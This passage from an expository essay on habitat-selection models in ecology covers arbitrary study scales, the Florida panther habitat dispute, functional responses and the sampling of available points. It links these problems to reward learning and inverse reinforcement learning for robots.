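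Researchers also often have no biological reason for the scales they compare. Wheatley and Johnson (2009), in *Factors limiting our understanding of ecological scale*, reviewed 79 multi-scale wildlife studies published between 1993 and 2007 in three journals. They counted a scale as non-arbitrary if the researchers linked it to some aspect of the animal's biology, such as its foraging distance, even by citing earlier work. A scale chosen only because it seemed representative or a good compromise counted as arbitrary. On average, about 70% of the scales were arbitrary. Researchers gave a biological reason for 45% of the scales in mammal studies, 23% in bird studies, and none in the reptile, amphibian and invertebrate studies.

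Wheatley and Johnson think the figure is explained by how researchers usually choose scales. Researchers base one scale on something biological, often the home range, then add a larger and a smaller one without a reason, so two of the three are arbitrary. Wheatley and Johnson also object that many studies change the resolution of the data or the list of variables along with the extent, so nobody can tell which change altered the result.

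Most of these criticisms do not apply to the grizzly study. Ciarniello and colleagues kept the resolution and the variables fixed, based the circles on measured movements, and used the bears' own positions to set the outer boundary. However, a biological reason for choosing a boundary is weaker than evidence that the boundary is right. The 80% cut-off was a judgement, and a circle based on a week's travel describes what a bear could reach in a week, which may not be what it was choosing among when the aircraft passed over.

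Both explanations can apply to the same study. The proportion of alpine land in the females' home ranges was nearly twice that in the mountains overall, which is useful to someone drawing a park boundary, whatever the cause. The coefficients alone can't support the separate claim that the females compared possible ranges and picked alpine ones.

### The Florida panther dispute

A disputed account of habitat preference entered regulation concerning the Florida panther, a puma subspecies reduced to a few dozen animals by the early 1990s. In 1995 David Maehr and James Cox published an influential analysis of panther locations. Readers concluded from it that panthers depend on forest, need patches larger than 500 hectares and are reluctant to cross 90 metres of open ground.

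The analysis covered only 23 panthers. According to *Panthers and Forests in South Florida* (Comiskey, Bass and colleagues, 2002), it left out more than 6,000 positions, over 40% of those available, from areas of fragmented forest in Big Cypress National Preserve and Everglades National Park. Omissions like this can distort a use-availability comparison. If the analyst keeps the omitted animals' land in the available domain, open country looks avoided. If the analyst drops that land too, the coefficients describe only the panthers that live among forests.

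Maehr conceded to the journalist Liza Gross that the paper should have explained the omission. He still thought it reasonable, because the Everglades panthers seemed close to extinction and the open country there was "atypical and unsuitable" habitat (Gross 2005, *Why Not the Best?*). But the study was supposed to determine which habitat was suitable, and an analyst who removes open country because it is unsuitable assumes part of the answer before fitting a model.

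Maehr and a colleague built the findings into the Panther Habitat Evaluation Model, which scored land that developers proposed to build on. Biologists at the US Fish and Wildlife Service had calculated that a road extension in Lee County would degrade 1,540 acres of habitat and that the county should preserve 250 acres elsewhere in return. The agency settled for 94 acres after using the model. Andrew Eller, an agency biologist, and the group Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility later filed a formal complaint, the *Data Quality Act Challenge to U.S. Fish & Wildlife Service Documents* (2004). They argued that labelling habitats "avoided" let permit applicants claim that they owed nothing for destroying them. Eller was a party to the dispute, but the agency's outgoing director upheld the challenge in 2005 and admitted that the agency had used flawed science.

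Beier, Vaughan and colleagues (2006) reviewed the research at the request of the federal and state wildlife agencies and found faults beyond the choice of boundary. In *Evaluating scientific inferences about the Florida panther*, they reported that the analyses behind the model had used "an inappropriate set of available habitats". Researchers had also left out almost half the data, ignored errors in the recorded positions and relied on daytime positions, although panthers rest by day and do much of their hunting at night.

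For *Habitat Selection by Critically Endangered Florida Panthers across the Diel Period* (2011), Onorato, Criffield and colleagues put satellite collars on 20 panthers and recorded 58,212 positions around the clock. They compared each animal's distances from six land-cover types with those of 20,000 random points in its home range. The panthers selected upland and wetland forest, as earlier studies had found, but they also selected marsh and prairie. Earlier analyses using the same distance method and the same kind of boundary had not found selection for open habitats, and one had found that panthers avoided open wetlands. Because the kind of boundary was the same, a change in the order of selection can't explain the new result. Onorato and colleagues attribute much of the difference to recording positions day and night, although they also had more animals and a larger study area than the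 one earlier satellite-collar study.

About 41% of the positions were outside forest patches. The paper describes the share more than 90 metres from forest in two ways, so it could be either 12% or 28% of all positions. Either figure is hard to reconcile with a rule that treats a 90-metre gap as a barrier.

Omitting the panthers in open country was itself a problem. Comiskey and colleagues found females in the Everglades whose home ranges were less than 10% forest. After agencies released eight Texas pumas in 1995 to relieve inbreeding, the panther population roughly doubled, and it grew fivefold in public areas that the forest criteria classed as unsuitable. Comiskey was a prominent critic of Maehr's work, but panthers breeding in supposedly unsuitable country are strong evidence against the classification. Their presence also suggests that the earlier gaps on the map may have existed because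 there were too few healthy panthers to fill the open country.

### Choosing the scale from the data

If a boundary can change a result this much, analysts would like to use the data to choose it. Paton and Matthiopoulos (2016), in *Defining the scale of habitat availability for models of habitat selection*, show why both large and small domains are risky.

A model fitted over a large domain averages the responses of animals that live among very different mixes of habitat, so it may miss local places of unusually high or low use. This problem is called *homogenisation*. A model fitted over a small domain has coefficients that depend on the habitat nearby, so it predicts badly elsewhere, a problem called *non-transferability*. In the bear study, for instance, a model fitted to alpine-rich home ranges could predict poorly in a valley with little alpine land.

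Paton and Matthiopoulos simulated landscapes with different gradients, numbers of habitats and degrees of fragmentation. They propose diagnostics for two problems, poor transferability at small scales and homogenisation at large ones, and expect both to be worst where habitat is highly fragmented or changes steeply. To reduce these problems, they treat the neighbourhood of each map cell as a sample with its own availability, and let the selection coefficients vary with the average conditions in that neighbourhood. This consistently reduced both problems in the simulations.

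This makes the choice of boundary less damaging, and it lets researchers use the method with data from one site, where it previously needed several. But the diagnostics test how a fitted model behaves, and a model can predict well even if its domain isn't the one the animal faced, as with the mountain females' three models. Predictive success is a reasonable basis for choosing a domain when the aim is to forecast where bears will be, but learning what they want also requires evidence about what they could reach and what they noticed.

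### Demonstrations in a setting the person chose

Ecologists' orders of selection suggest a problem for robots that learn from demonstrations. A person has usually made larger choices before the recording starts, such as where to live or which tools to buy, and those choices determine which alternatives are available during the demonstration.

Suppose an assistant learns what someone likes in a walk by recording the routes they take from home. Their usual routes are 60% tree-lined, compared with an average of 70% for the possible routes in their leafy district and 20% for the whole city. The fitted weight on trees is negative if the assistant defines the choice set as local routes of similar length, but positive if it includes similar routes across the city.

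The local weight may be good enough for planning another walk in the same district. In a new city with few trees, it would lead to routes along the barest streets. The citywide weight would work better there, but at home it would favour routes with more trees than the person chooses. The person may like a mix of trees and sun, which a single weight on tree cover can't represent.

Widening the choice set can also lead to the mistake shown in the owl simulation. The person may have moved to the leafy district for its rent or its schools, in which case the trees around their home are weak evidence of where they like to walk. A more careful assistant could treat the choice of home as a separate observation with its own choice set, and multiply its probability by that of the routes, as Jeon and colleagues' framework allows. It would then need to know which homes the person could have afforded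 when they moved, which it can't learn from a recording of their walks.

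## When preferences vary with what is available

Even when an analyst defines the available domain correctly, selection coefficients can differ from place to place, because animals may behave differently where a habitat is scarce. These changes in behavior are called functional responses, a term from the study of predators. In 1959 C. S. Holling described how the number of prey a predator eats changes with prey density, and in 1998 Atle Mysterud and Rolf Ims applied the concept to how an animal's relative use of a habitat changes with the habitat's availability.

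One simple cause is a need that the animal can satisfy, such as the elk's fixed hours of grazing. McLoughlin, Morris and colleagues (2010) explain in *Considering ecological dynamics in resource selection functions* that a required resource may then look preferred when it is rare and avoided when it is common. Suppose one deer has to feed in meadow for six hours a day, a quarter of its time, and has no other use for it, while another selects meadow three times as strongly as other land wherever it lives.

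| Meadow's share of the range | Fixed need: time in meadow | Fixed need: selection ratio | Fixed need: β | Constant selection: time in meadow | Constant selection: selection ratio | Constant selection: β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 25% | 5.0 | +1.85 | 14% | 2.7 | +1.10 |
| 10% | 25% | 2.5 | +1.10 | 25% | 2.5 | +1.10 |
| 25% | 25% | 1.0 | 0 | 50% | 2.0 | +1.10 |
| 50% | 25% | 0.5 | −1.10 | 75% | 1.5 | +1.10 |

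The two deer behave identically where meadow covers 10% of the range. An analyst who tracked them only there would predict that either deer would spend 75% of its time in meadow if moved to a range that was half meadow, but the deer with the fixed need would spend 25%.

The selection ratio falls for both deer. For the deer with constant selection, it falls because the animal can't spend more than 100% of its time in meadow, so the ratio must approach 1 as meadow takes over the range. The coefficient corrects for this and stays at 1.10. For the deer with the fixed need, the coefficient also falls and changes sign, even though the animal spends the same six hours a day doing the same thing. A changing coefficient is therefore good evidence that a single weight on meadow doesn't describe the animal, but it doesn't reliably show that the animal's needs have changed.

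### Food and cover

Real deer show something close to the fixed need. *Holling meets habitat selection* analysed 15,267 positions from 17 female and 19 male roe deer in Germany's Bavarian Forest National Park. The researchers divided the park into 11 types of land cover and measured how much of each type every deer had in its home range each month. They modelled how the deer's use of each type varied with its availability, then fitted Holling's curves to the model's predictions. The commonest was his type II curve:

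u = a · r / (b + r)

Here r is the habitat's share of the home range and u is its share of the deer's time. The number a is a ceiling on use, and b is the availability at which use reaches half that ceiling. Use equals availability when r = a − b. When r is lower, the deer use the habitat more than its availability would predict, and when r is higher, they use it less.

For males in cultivated meadow at midnight in June, a was 0.24 and b was 0.01. On this curve, a male spends 12% of his time in meadow when it covers 1% of his range, 22% when it covers 10%, and never more than 24%. He appears to prefer meadow until it covers 23% of his range, and to avoid it beyond that.

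The researchers explain the ceiling as a trade-off between food and cover. Cultivated meadow in the park had about 299 grams of dry plant matter per cubic metre, compared with 54 in old mixed forest, but vegetation taller than two metres covered only 16% of the meadow and 73% of the forest. A deer with a full stomach gains little from more meadow and is safer ruminating under cover. Use of young tree stands, which offer both food and cover, levelled off only slightly, as this explanation would predict. However, the researchers inferred the deer's behaviour from the habitat and the time of day, without observing it.

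A curve that levels off isn't enough to show that selection has changed. If an animal selects a habitat w times as strongly as all other land, its use is

u = w · r / (1 + (w − 1) · r)

This is also a type II curve, with a = w/(w − 1) and b = 1/(w − 1), but a − b always equals 1, so use never drops below availability. The roe deer curve differs because it crosses over at 23%. The researchers restricted a to values between 0 and 1, which excludes constant selection for any habitat with w above 1, and they acknowledge that their two-step method makes confidence intervals hard to calculate. They also report a crossover at 26% for unmanaged meadow, but that habitat made up only 1.4% of the average home range, which means few deer can have had enough of it to test the figure.

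### Changes in use and changes in selection

Holbrook and colleagues (2019), in *Functional responses in habitat selection*, observe that most studies assume selection stays constant as availability changes. Researchers who do test for functional responses use various methods and pay little attention to whether the method affects the conclusion. Holbrook and colleagues examined this by comparing the methods on data from Canada lynx and woodland caribou.

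Analysts can test separately for changes in use and changes in selection. To test for a change in use, they plot the average conditions at used places against the average available conditions and check whether the difference between them stays the same, which is a comparison on the additive scale. To test for a change in selection, they plot the logarithms of the same averages and check whether the ratio of the averages stays the same. In either test, a slope of 1 means no functional response.

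Whether preference appears to change with availability can depend on whether it is measured as a difference or a ratio. Suppose birds always nest where there is 80% as much bare ground as in the landscape as a whole. If the landscape average rises from 10% to 20%, the average at nests rises from 8% to 16%. The difference doubles from 2 to 4 percentage points, but the ratio stays at 0.8.

*Effects of large‐scale disturbance on animal space use* applied both tests to greater sage-grouse, ground-nesting birds that depend on sagebrush. In summer 2018, a fire burned more than 40,000 hectares of a study site in eastern Idaho where researchers were already tracking the birds. A second site nearby did not burn. Between 2015 and 2020, the researchers recorded 309 nests from 269 females carrying satellite transmitters. They defined the available land as sage-grouse habitat within 18 km of where they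 had trapped the birds, and sampled its vegetation at 500 random points. Inside the burned area, average sagebrush cover fell from 24% to less than 1%.

The two scales mostly agreed, except on bare ground, which rose by 84% at random points on the burned site. As bare ground spread, the difference between the nests and the landscape grew, but the researchers detected no change in the ratio. The number of species of forbs (broad-leaved herbs) around nests also changed on the additive scale only. Each data point was one site in one year, so the nesting tests had just nine points, and their failure to detect a change is weak evidence that the ratio was constant.

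The researchers interpret responses on the additive scale as evidence that the pattern wasn't just an artefact of changing availability. The deer with the fixed need is a counterexample, because its use never changes and its slope is zero on both scales. The clearest sage-grouse result is similar. Average sagebrush cover at nests stayed above 25% even where the average available cover was below 15%, and after the fire the researchers found no nests inside the burned area. The simplest reading is that the birds needed the same amount of cover before and after the fire, and went where it remained.

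A constant coefficient also doesn't generally produce a constant gap or a constant ratio between use and availability. If shrub height follows a bell curve, a fixed β raises the average height at used places above the available average by β times the variance, so the gap is constant as long as the variance is. For a habitat's share of the land, neither the gap nor the ratio is constant, as the example of the deer with constant selection shows.

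### Mixing activities

The deer with the fixed need can also be described as having two activities. It feeds only in meadow and does everything else elsewhere. Its preference during each activity is constant, but an analyst who pools all the positions gets a coefficient that varies with the amount of meadow.

Separating activities requires knowing what the animal was doing. *Beyond use versus availability* (Wilson, Gilbert-Norton and Gese, 2012) analysed 1,246 daylight observations of 28 coyotes from four packs during the gestation season. Observers had watched the coyotes through spotting scopes in Yellowstone's Lamar Valley between 1991 and 1993. The coyotes were hunting in 378 observations, lying down in 431 and travelling in 437. For each observation, the researchers drew ten random points from the pack's territory. They then fitted one model to all the observations and a separate model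 to each activity. The available points were the same in every model.

Coyotes selected mesic (moist) meadow significantly more than forest when hunting and significantly less than forest when lying down. For travelling coyotes, the best model did not include vegetation type. The paper's abstract describes the pooled result as avoidance of mesic meadow, but its results section reports that selection for meadow was similar to selection for forest. Either way, the pooled model did not show the meadow's importance for hunting. Another study in the same valley had found that moist grassland held the greatest mass of small mammals, which supports the hunting result.

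The pooled estimate depends on how often the analyst recorded each activity. Suppose meadow covers 10% of a territory and accounts for 20% of hunting positions, 2% of lying positions and 10% of travelling positions. With the coyote study's number of observations for each activity, 10% of all positions would be in meadow, and the animals would look indifferent to it. If the observers had recorded twice as many lying positions, the figure would be 8%, which would look like avoidance, even though the coyotes hunted in the same places.

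Wilson and colleagues acknowledge that few researchers can watch animals this closely. Researchers usually infer activities from movement instead, for example by treating slow, winding tracks as foraging, but they often can't check how many positions this misclassifies.

### Coefficients that depend on the landscape

Conservation planners often want to know where animals will go once a landscape has changed, and fixed coefficients are a poor guide if selection changes with it. Matthiopoulos, Hebblewhite and colleagues (2011), in *Generalized functional responses for species distributions*, let each coefficient depend on the availability of every habitat. In the simplest version, with food and cover as the features, the coefficient for food in landscape k is

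β_food,k = γ + δ₁ · (average food in k) + δ₂ · (average cover in k)

and the coefficient for cover has the same form with its own γ and δs. The number γ is the part that doesn't depend on availability, and the δs describe how selection for food shifts as the landscape becomes richer in food or cover. The analyst needs data from several landscapes, because the averages don't vary within one. More elaborate versions add the averages of squared features, which lets selection depend on how variable the landscape is.

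Suppose an analyst has coefficients for the deer with the fixed need, estimated from ranges with 10% and 25% meadow, and draws a straight line between them. For a range with 15% meadow, the line predicts that the deer will spend 27% of its time in meadow, close to the true 25%. A fixed coefficient from the 10% range predicts 35%. At 50% meadow, outside the range of the data, the line predicts 14% and the fixed coefficient predicts 75%. The line is closer to the true 25%, but it is still badly wrong because the real relationship is curved.

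Matthiopoulos and colleagues found a similar pattern in a simulation of an animal that alternates between feeding and hiding. They fitted models to ten landscapes with food and cover set between 1 and 100, then predicted the animal's use of three new ones. Models with generalised functional responses did no better than a standard model, whose coefficients varied between landscapes without explanation, when food and cover were both 50, but did considerably better when food was 80 and cover was 60. Every model did poorly when both were 120, above the range used for fitting, although two of the more flexible models predicted use better than the others.

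They also tested the method on 11 wolves, each time fitting the models to ten and predicting the eleventh. The generalised model gave better predictions for eight of the 11. This is encouraging but weak evidence, since if each model were equally likely to predict better, a result at least this good would occur about 11% of the time. The wolves also came from only five packs, so at least seven of them had a packmate from similar surroundings in the fitting data.

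As a harder test, the sage-grouse researchers refitted their models to data from before the Idaho fire and used them to predict where the birds would go after it. They divided the predictions into ten categories, from low to high expected use, and calculated the rank correlation between category and the number of bird positions recorded in it.

| Breeding stage | Coefficients vary with availability | Fixed coefficients |
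|---|---|---|
| Nesting | −0.36 | 0.19 |
| First weeks with chicks | 0.62 | 0.01 |
| Later weeks with chicks | −0.03 | −0.54 |

With ten categories, a correlation has to reach about 0.65 in either direction to be statistically distinguishable from zero, and none of these does. Letting the coefficients vary improved predictions for both stages with chicks but worsened them for nesting, perhaps because availability varied more in the chick data. For birds with chicks, the researchers measured availability around each female's nest, so the data covered dozens of different surroundings. For nesting, they measured it once per site and year, which gave only a few site-year combinations before the fire, none resembling a burned landscape.

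Models fitted to all the years closely matched nesting after the fire (correlation 0.96), but the data used to fit them included those nests. The researchers conclude that allowing for availability may not be enough for reliable prediction, which may require observing animals across a wider range of conditions than exists before a disturbance.

Selection can also change while the landscape stays the same. McLoughlin and colleagues point out that animals may occupy only the most productive land when their numbers are low and spread into poorer land as the population grows. Predators can change selection too, as when wolves returned to Yellowstone and elk shifted in summer towards habitat where they could avoid them. Researchers who model changing coefficients as a response to availability alone could attribute such shifts to the wrong cause.

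### Learned rewards in a new environment

A robot that learns a reward in one environment can also fail in another. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, prove that even unlimited, error-free feedback in one environment can leave the reward ambiguous. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features, so each preference for one trajectory over another gives the robot an inequality:

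θ · (features of the preferred trajectory − features of the other) ≥ 0

The robot can learn about a feature only if the available trajectories differ in it. If every route through a building crosses exactly three metres of carpet, the person's choice of route cannot show whether they like or dislike carpet. The robot could then learn a reward that fits every choice made in that building and still behave badly in another where some routes avoid carpet.

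Larian and colleagues tested a remedy in two kinds of simulated grid world, one plain and one with lava. For each kind, they generated 50 layouts that shared the same true reward and held out ten for testing. Their algorithm picks the layouts that together allow the most informative contrasts, then picks the feedback to give in each. They compared it with feedback drawn at random across layouts, using the same number of queries. They measured regret, the reward lost in the held-out layouts by acting on the learned reward instead of the true one. With their algorithm, regret was zero in the plain grids and close to zero in the lava grids. Random feedback did worse in both.

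The algorithm's advantage came from choosing layouts and feedback that exposed different aspects of the reward, not from using more layouts. With demonstrations in the plain grids, for instance, it used 4.3 layouts on average, while random selection used 5.2. But the held-out layouts came from the same generator as the training ones, so the test covered only familiar conditions. The algorithm also relied on a teacher who already knew the true reward.

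The result addresses a different problem from the one ecologists face with functional responses. In the grid worlds, the reward is the same everywhere, but the robot has too few contrasts to identify it. For the fixed-need deer, the analyst has plenty of contrasts, but no single weight fits them all.

People have needs like this too. Suppose someone visiting a city for eight hours likes to spend two of them in parks. In a city that is 10% park, an assistant that scores each hour separately, as a habitat-selection function scores places, would learn a weight of +1.10 for parks. In a city that is half park, it would then expect the person to want six hours there, because the weight reflects how scarce parks were in the first city.

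Adding more environments wouldn't let a single weight on park time describe the person's preferences. If the person prefers two hours in the park to none, other things being equal, the inequality requires the weight to be zero or positive. If the person also prefers two hours to six, it requires the weight to be zero or negative. Only zero satisfies both conditions, so the assistant would conclude that the person doesn't care about parks.

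The ecologists' remedy would be to let the weight depend on how much park the city has. In reward learning, a robot can instead score a whole day at once. A reward that rises until the person has had two hours of park and falls after that would be the same in every city. This seems the better option where it is feasible, because it describes the person's need and doesn't have to be refitted whenever the amount of park changes. However, the designer has to know which total matters, and time spent walking through a park to reach a station probably shouldn't count. As with the coyotes, the assistant would first have to separate the person's activities.

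An experiment could compare the two remedies by collecting people's choices in settings with different amounts of some amenity, fitting both kinds of reward, and predicting choices in settings with much more or much less of that amenity. Testing only within the original range would be too easy, because every model did equally well in the middle in the simulation by Matthiopoulos and colleagues.

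## Sampling and weighting the alternatives

After choosing a domain and a model, an analyst still has to calculate the normalising sum, which usually has too many terms to add up in full. The grizzly study area in British Columbia would contain about 20 million map cells 30 metres across. A robot that can move in four directions has about a trillion possible paths of 20 steps. The sum also changes with the coefficients, so a computer fitting the model has to recalculate it for every set of values it tries.

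When places vary continuously, the sum over alternatives becomes an integral. Michelot, Klappstein and colleagues (2023) explain in *Understanding step selection analysis through numerical integration* that this integral generally has no exact solution, because selection strength depends on maps of features such as vegetation and terrain, which follow no convenient formula. Analysts therefore estimate it from a sample of the alternatives. This adds error, separate from any mistake about which alternatives were available to the chooser.

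### What the random points are for

Ecologists usually fit habitat-selection functions by logistic regression, a method for predicting which of two classes something belongs to. They label each used place 1 and each randomly drawn available place 0. The animal may have visited some of the places labeled 0, although the label can be read as meaning that it refused them. In 2004 Keating and Cherry raised this as a problem of "contamination", since used places are mixed in with the supposed absences.

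The algebra shows why the labels are harmless. Suppose an analyst has n₁ used points, drawn from u(x), and n₀ available points, drawn from a(x). By Bayes' rule, the odds that a point with features x came from the used sample are n₁u(x)/n₀a(x). Substituting the use-availability formula for u(x) cancels a(x) and leaves

log odds = ln(n₁/n₀) − ln Z + βx

where Z is the normalising sum. The slope is the selection coefficient β, and the intercept absorbs both Z and the ratio of the two samples. Fithian and Hastie (2013), in *Finite-sample equivalence in statistical models for presence-only data*, give this derivation, and no step of it requires the animal to have been absent from the random points. They also ask what presence at a random point would even mean, since an animal could be on the exact spot, within 100 metres or within a kilometre.

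The model behind the regression is a *Poisson point process*, which scatters points independently over a map with an expected density of exp(α + βx) per unit area. Its likelihood contains the integral of that density over the whole region, and the available points serve to estimate it. Warton and Shepherd (2010) prove in *Poisson point process models solve the "pseudo-absence problem" for presence-only data* that the logistic slopes converge to those of the point process as the number of available points grows. For this reason, Northrup and colleagues consider the contamination critique largely irrelevant to current practice.

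The critique would still apply to anyone who read the fitted probabilities literally. When Warton and Shepherd moved from a 2 km grid of available points to a 500 m grid, the fitted probability at any one location changed by a factor of 16, while the expected density of records hardly changed.

### How many points are enough

The logistic slope equals β for any ratio of available to used points if the model has the right form. If the form is wrong, the ratio affects the answer. For Johnson's fish, a single coefficient for energy implied that the fish selected C 6.4 times as strongly as B. Logistic regression on points in exactly Johnson's proportions gives this instead:

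| Available points per used point | Selection for C relative to B |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9.6 |
| 10 | 6.8 |
| 100 | 6.5 |
| Point process | 6.4 |

These figures contain no random error. With one available point per used point, 85% of the points for food C are used, and a probability that high cannot rise much further. The regression therefore gives less weight to the modest step from B to C and more to the much larger step from A to B. This ceiling effect, as Fithian and Hastie call it, disappears as available points increasingly outnumber used ones, because every fitted probability becomes small.

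Their remedy is to give each available point a very large weight in the regression. With a weight of 1,000, the fish example gives 6.4 even with one available point per used point. They suggest the weight is probably large enough once the highest fitted probability falls below about 0.001. But weighting doesn't make a small random sample more representative, so a hundred heavily weighted points can still misrepresent a complicated landscape.

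Warton and Shepherd found that using too few available points made coefficient estimates unreliable. They modelled 721 records of the tree *Angophora costata* in a region of 86,000 km² near Sydney. With 86,227 available points on a 1 km grid, logistic regression and the point process model agreed to within 1% on most coefficients. With 1,000 random points, no coefficient was reliable beyond its first digit, and the standard errors were 30–80% larger. For example, the linear coefficient for minimum temperature was −9.91 instead of about −16.3, although this term is only part of temperature's effect because the model also included squared terms and interactions. At the time, ecologists commonly used between 1,000 and 10,000 points.

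Many studies used far fewer available points relative to their data. *Why sampling ratio matters* examined 65 samples in 59 papers published between 2005 and 2016, and found that most had between one and three available points per used point, with no reason given for the choice.

Current guidance is to test whether the available sample is large enough rather than rely on a fixed ratio of available to used points. Gerber and colleagues advise analysts to fit the model, draw a larger available sample, and refit, repeating until the coefficients and their uncertainty stop changing. They suggest starting with 10 available points per used point and increasing by 10 until there are at least 100. For logistic regression, they also recommend giving each available point a large weight, such as 1,000. Analysts can instead avoid random sampling by placing one available point in every cell of the environmental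 map.

The number of available points needed per used point varies widely. *Crop use structures resource selection strategies for African elephants* tested ratios from 20 to 50 on some of the animals and found that estimates stabilised at 30. *Shrub and vegetation cover predict resource selection use by an endangered species*, a study of desert lizards, found one available point per used point adequate. A more varied landscape needs more points, so neither figure is a safe default for another study.

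Advice has differed for step-selection models, which compare each movement with others the animal might have made from the same position. *Applications of step-selection functions in ecology and conservation*, a 2014 review, suggested even one random step per observed step could be enough. Gerber and colleagues recommend the same convergence test for these models as for any other. Michelot and colleagues give a reason to prefer the test. A random sample gives an unbiased estimate of the integral, but the likelihood uses the integral's logarithm, which biases the coefficients, and this bias shrinks only as points are added.

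### A precise answer for the wrong area

An analysis can pass the convergence test and still have the wrong domain. In the meadow example from Beyer and colleagues, β is +0.94 if half the accessible land is meadow. If the analyst instead draws 100 available points from an area that is 90% meadow, the estimate will centre on about −1.25, with a standard error of 0.33 from the random points alone. With 10,000 points, the standard error falls to 0.03 and the estimate stays close to −1.25.

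Northrup, Hooten and colleagues (2013) studied both problems in *Practical guidance on characterizing availability in resource selection functions*, using simulations and satellite-tracked positions of mule deer. Their code, published as *Supplement 1. R code used in simulations and .R data files* (Northrup, Hooten and colleagues, 2016), contains three simulations. Each generates used points from a known selection function, then fits models with available points from either the matching area or a mismatched one. One uses real elevations from Colorado's Piceance Basin, and the other two use artificial landscapes. The code also uses data from one deer to test how the coefficients for elevation, slope and distance to roads converge as the available sample grows.

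The researchers found that the size and extent of the available sample both influenced the coefficients, and that assessing and sampling the extent incorrectly caused bias. The bias was worse when nearby places had similar features. This is probably because moving the boundary changes the average elevation in a landscape with a broad valley on one side and a ridge on the other, whereas almost any large area of a finely mixed landscape contains the same proportions of each habitat.

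Analysts therefore need to check the number of points and the area they come from separately. Adding points fixes the numerical error, but correcting the area requires information about the animal. In their later review, Northrup and colleagues recommend repeating the analysis with several definitions of availability. They also warn that calling a result "conditional on availability" doesn't make it valid if large parts of the assumed area were inaccessible.

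### When the sampling is uneven

A third source of error is a sample that covers the right area but over-represents some parts of it and under-represents others. This can happen if field crews measure vegetation mostly near tracks, or if a study's designer deliberately takes extra points in a scarce habitat to describe it well.

Let h(x) be the distribution the analyst actually sampled and a(x) the true availability. Logistic regression compares u(x) with h(x), so it recovers w(x) · a(x)/h(x) instead of w(x). If the analyst sampled one habitat k times too often relative to another, a/h for that habitat is smaller by a factor of k. Its coefficient, measured against the other habitat, becomes

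β − ln k

For k = 3 the shift is about −1.1. The elk selected meadow nine times as strongly as forest. If the analyst samples meadow three times too often, meadow makes up 25% of the available points instead of 10%, and the elk seems to select it only three times as strongly as forest. With the same oversampling, a habitat with a true coefficient of +0.5 would get an estimate of −0.6 and look avoided.

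Drawing more points at the same rates doesn't change the shift, so the convergence test can't detect it. An analyst who knows the rates can correct for a habitat over-sampled by a factor of k by giving each of its points a weight of 1/k or, if the habitat has its own coefficient, by adding ln k to the fitted value. For a continuous feature x, if the sampling rate grows as exp(δx), the coefficient shifts by −δ.

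The used points can also be sampled unevenly. *Identifying and correcting spatial bias in opportunistic citizen science data* compared public sightings of wild ungulates in Norway with positions from tracked animals. In the tracking data, the average coefficients on distance to roads were 0.779 for roe deer and 0.613 for wild reindeer, which indicates that both kept away from roads. With sightings as the used points and randomly drawn available points, the coefficients were −0.036 and −0.406. People report animals from the places they visit, and many people reach those places by road.

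The Norwegian researchers responded by drawing the available points according to a model of where observers are likely to be. If the used and available points are skewed toward observers in the same way, the skew cancels in the ratio of used to available. But the observer model needs evidence beyond the sightings, as Fithian and Hastie illustrate with koalas, whose recorded sightings cluster near roads and cities. If roads affect both where koalas live and where people observe them, the two effects are summed in one coefficient, and sightings alone can't separate them.

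### McFadden's correction

Economists met the same problem with people. In 1978 Daniel McFadden, whose random utility model lies behind the Boltzmann formula, was studying where people choose to live, a choice with far too many alternatives to include them all. He showed that an analyst can use a small sample of alternatives if the model accounts for how the sample was produced. Guevara (2022), in *A Note on "A survey of preference estimation with unobserved choice set*, sets out the result. Let D be the sampled set, Vᵢ the value of option i apart from its random part, and π(D | i) the probability that the analyst's procedure would have produced D if the person had chosen i. Then the analyst should use

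P(i | D) = exp(Vᵢ + ln π(D | i)) / Σ exp(Vⱼ + ln π(D | j))

with the sum over the options j in D.

If the analyst takes the chosen home and adds a fixed number of others, each with the same chance of inclusion, π(D | i) is the same for every option and cancels. Ordinary Boltzmann estimation is then correct for any sample size, though smaller samples give less precise estimates.

The correction doesn't cancel when some options are more likely to be sampled than others. Suppose the analyst draws repeatedly from all the homes, with probability qⱼ of drawing home j each time, and adds the chosen home if it is missing. The correction for home j is ln(nⱼ/qⱼ), apart from a constant, where nⱼ is the number of times home j appears. If each city-centre flat is three times as likely to be drawn as each suburban house, a flat that appears once receives a correction ln 3 lower than a house that appears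 once. This correction removes the bias that over-sampling meadow caused in the elk example.

Without the correction, estimates from a subset of the true consideration set are not generally consistent, meaning they do not necessarily approach the truth as data accumulate. Guevara wrote the note because Crawford, Griffith and Iaria had said in a 2021 survey that any such subset would give consistent estimates. They proposed building the set from a person's past choices, which over-represents the options the person likes. Guevara shows that the correction approximately cancels in this case if there are many past choices and the person's tastes, the options considered and their attributes have not changed.

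McFadden's result requires every sampled option to belong to the true choice set. The correction lets an analyst leave out thousands of homes the buyer considered, but it can't correct for including one the buyer never knew existed. In the peanut example, the cheap packet would still mislead the robot.

### Sampling trajectories for a robot

In inverse reinforcement learning, the sum has more terms because the alternatives are whole trajectories. *Relative Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Boularias, Kober and Peters, 2011) starts from a baseline policy, which represents how the agent would act without the reward's influence. The model gives a trajectory τ a probability proportional to b(τ) · exp(r(τ)), where b(τ) is its probability under the baseline. This is the use-availability formula with b(τ) in place of availability.

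The robot estimates the normalising sum from K trajectories drawn with known probabilities q(τ):

Z ≈ (1/K) Σ b(τₖ) · exp(r(τₖ)) / q(τₖ)

This is *importance sampling*. Dividing by q stops a trajectory from counting for more merely because the sampler produces it often. Learning then proceeds as follows:

1. Run a sampling policy to collect trajectories.
2. Weight each one by b · exp(r)/q, using the current estimate of the reward.
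3. Compare the demonstrator's average features with the weighted average for the sample.
4. Raise the reward on features the demonstrator has more of, lower it on those the demonstrator has less of, and repeat from step 2 until the averages match.

The physics of the environment affects b and q equally and cancels, so the robot doesn't need a model of it.

The choice of q affects how many samples the robot needs. Suppose there are 100 routes that count equally in the model, and exp(r) is 20 for ten of them and 1 for the other ninety, so the true sum is 290. If the robot samples routes evenly, the estimate from a single draw has a standard deviation of 570. If it draws one of the ten good routes half the time, the standard deviation is 110, so it needs about 1/27 as many samples for the same accuracy. But if it then omits the division by q and treats the sample as even, it will estimate the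 sum at 1,050 and assume that the person turned down much better alternatives than they had.

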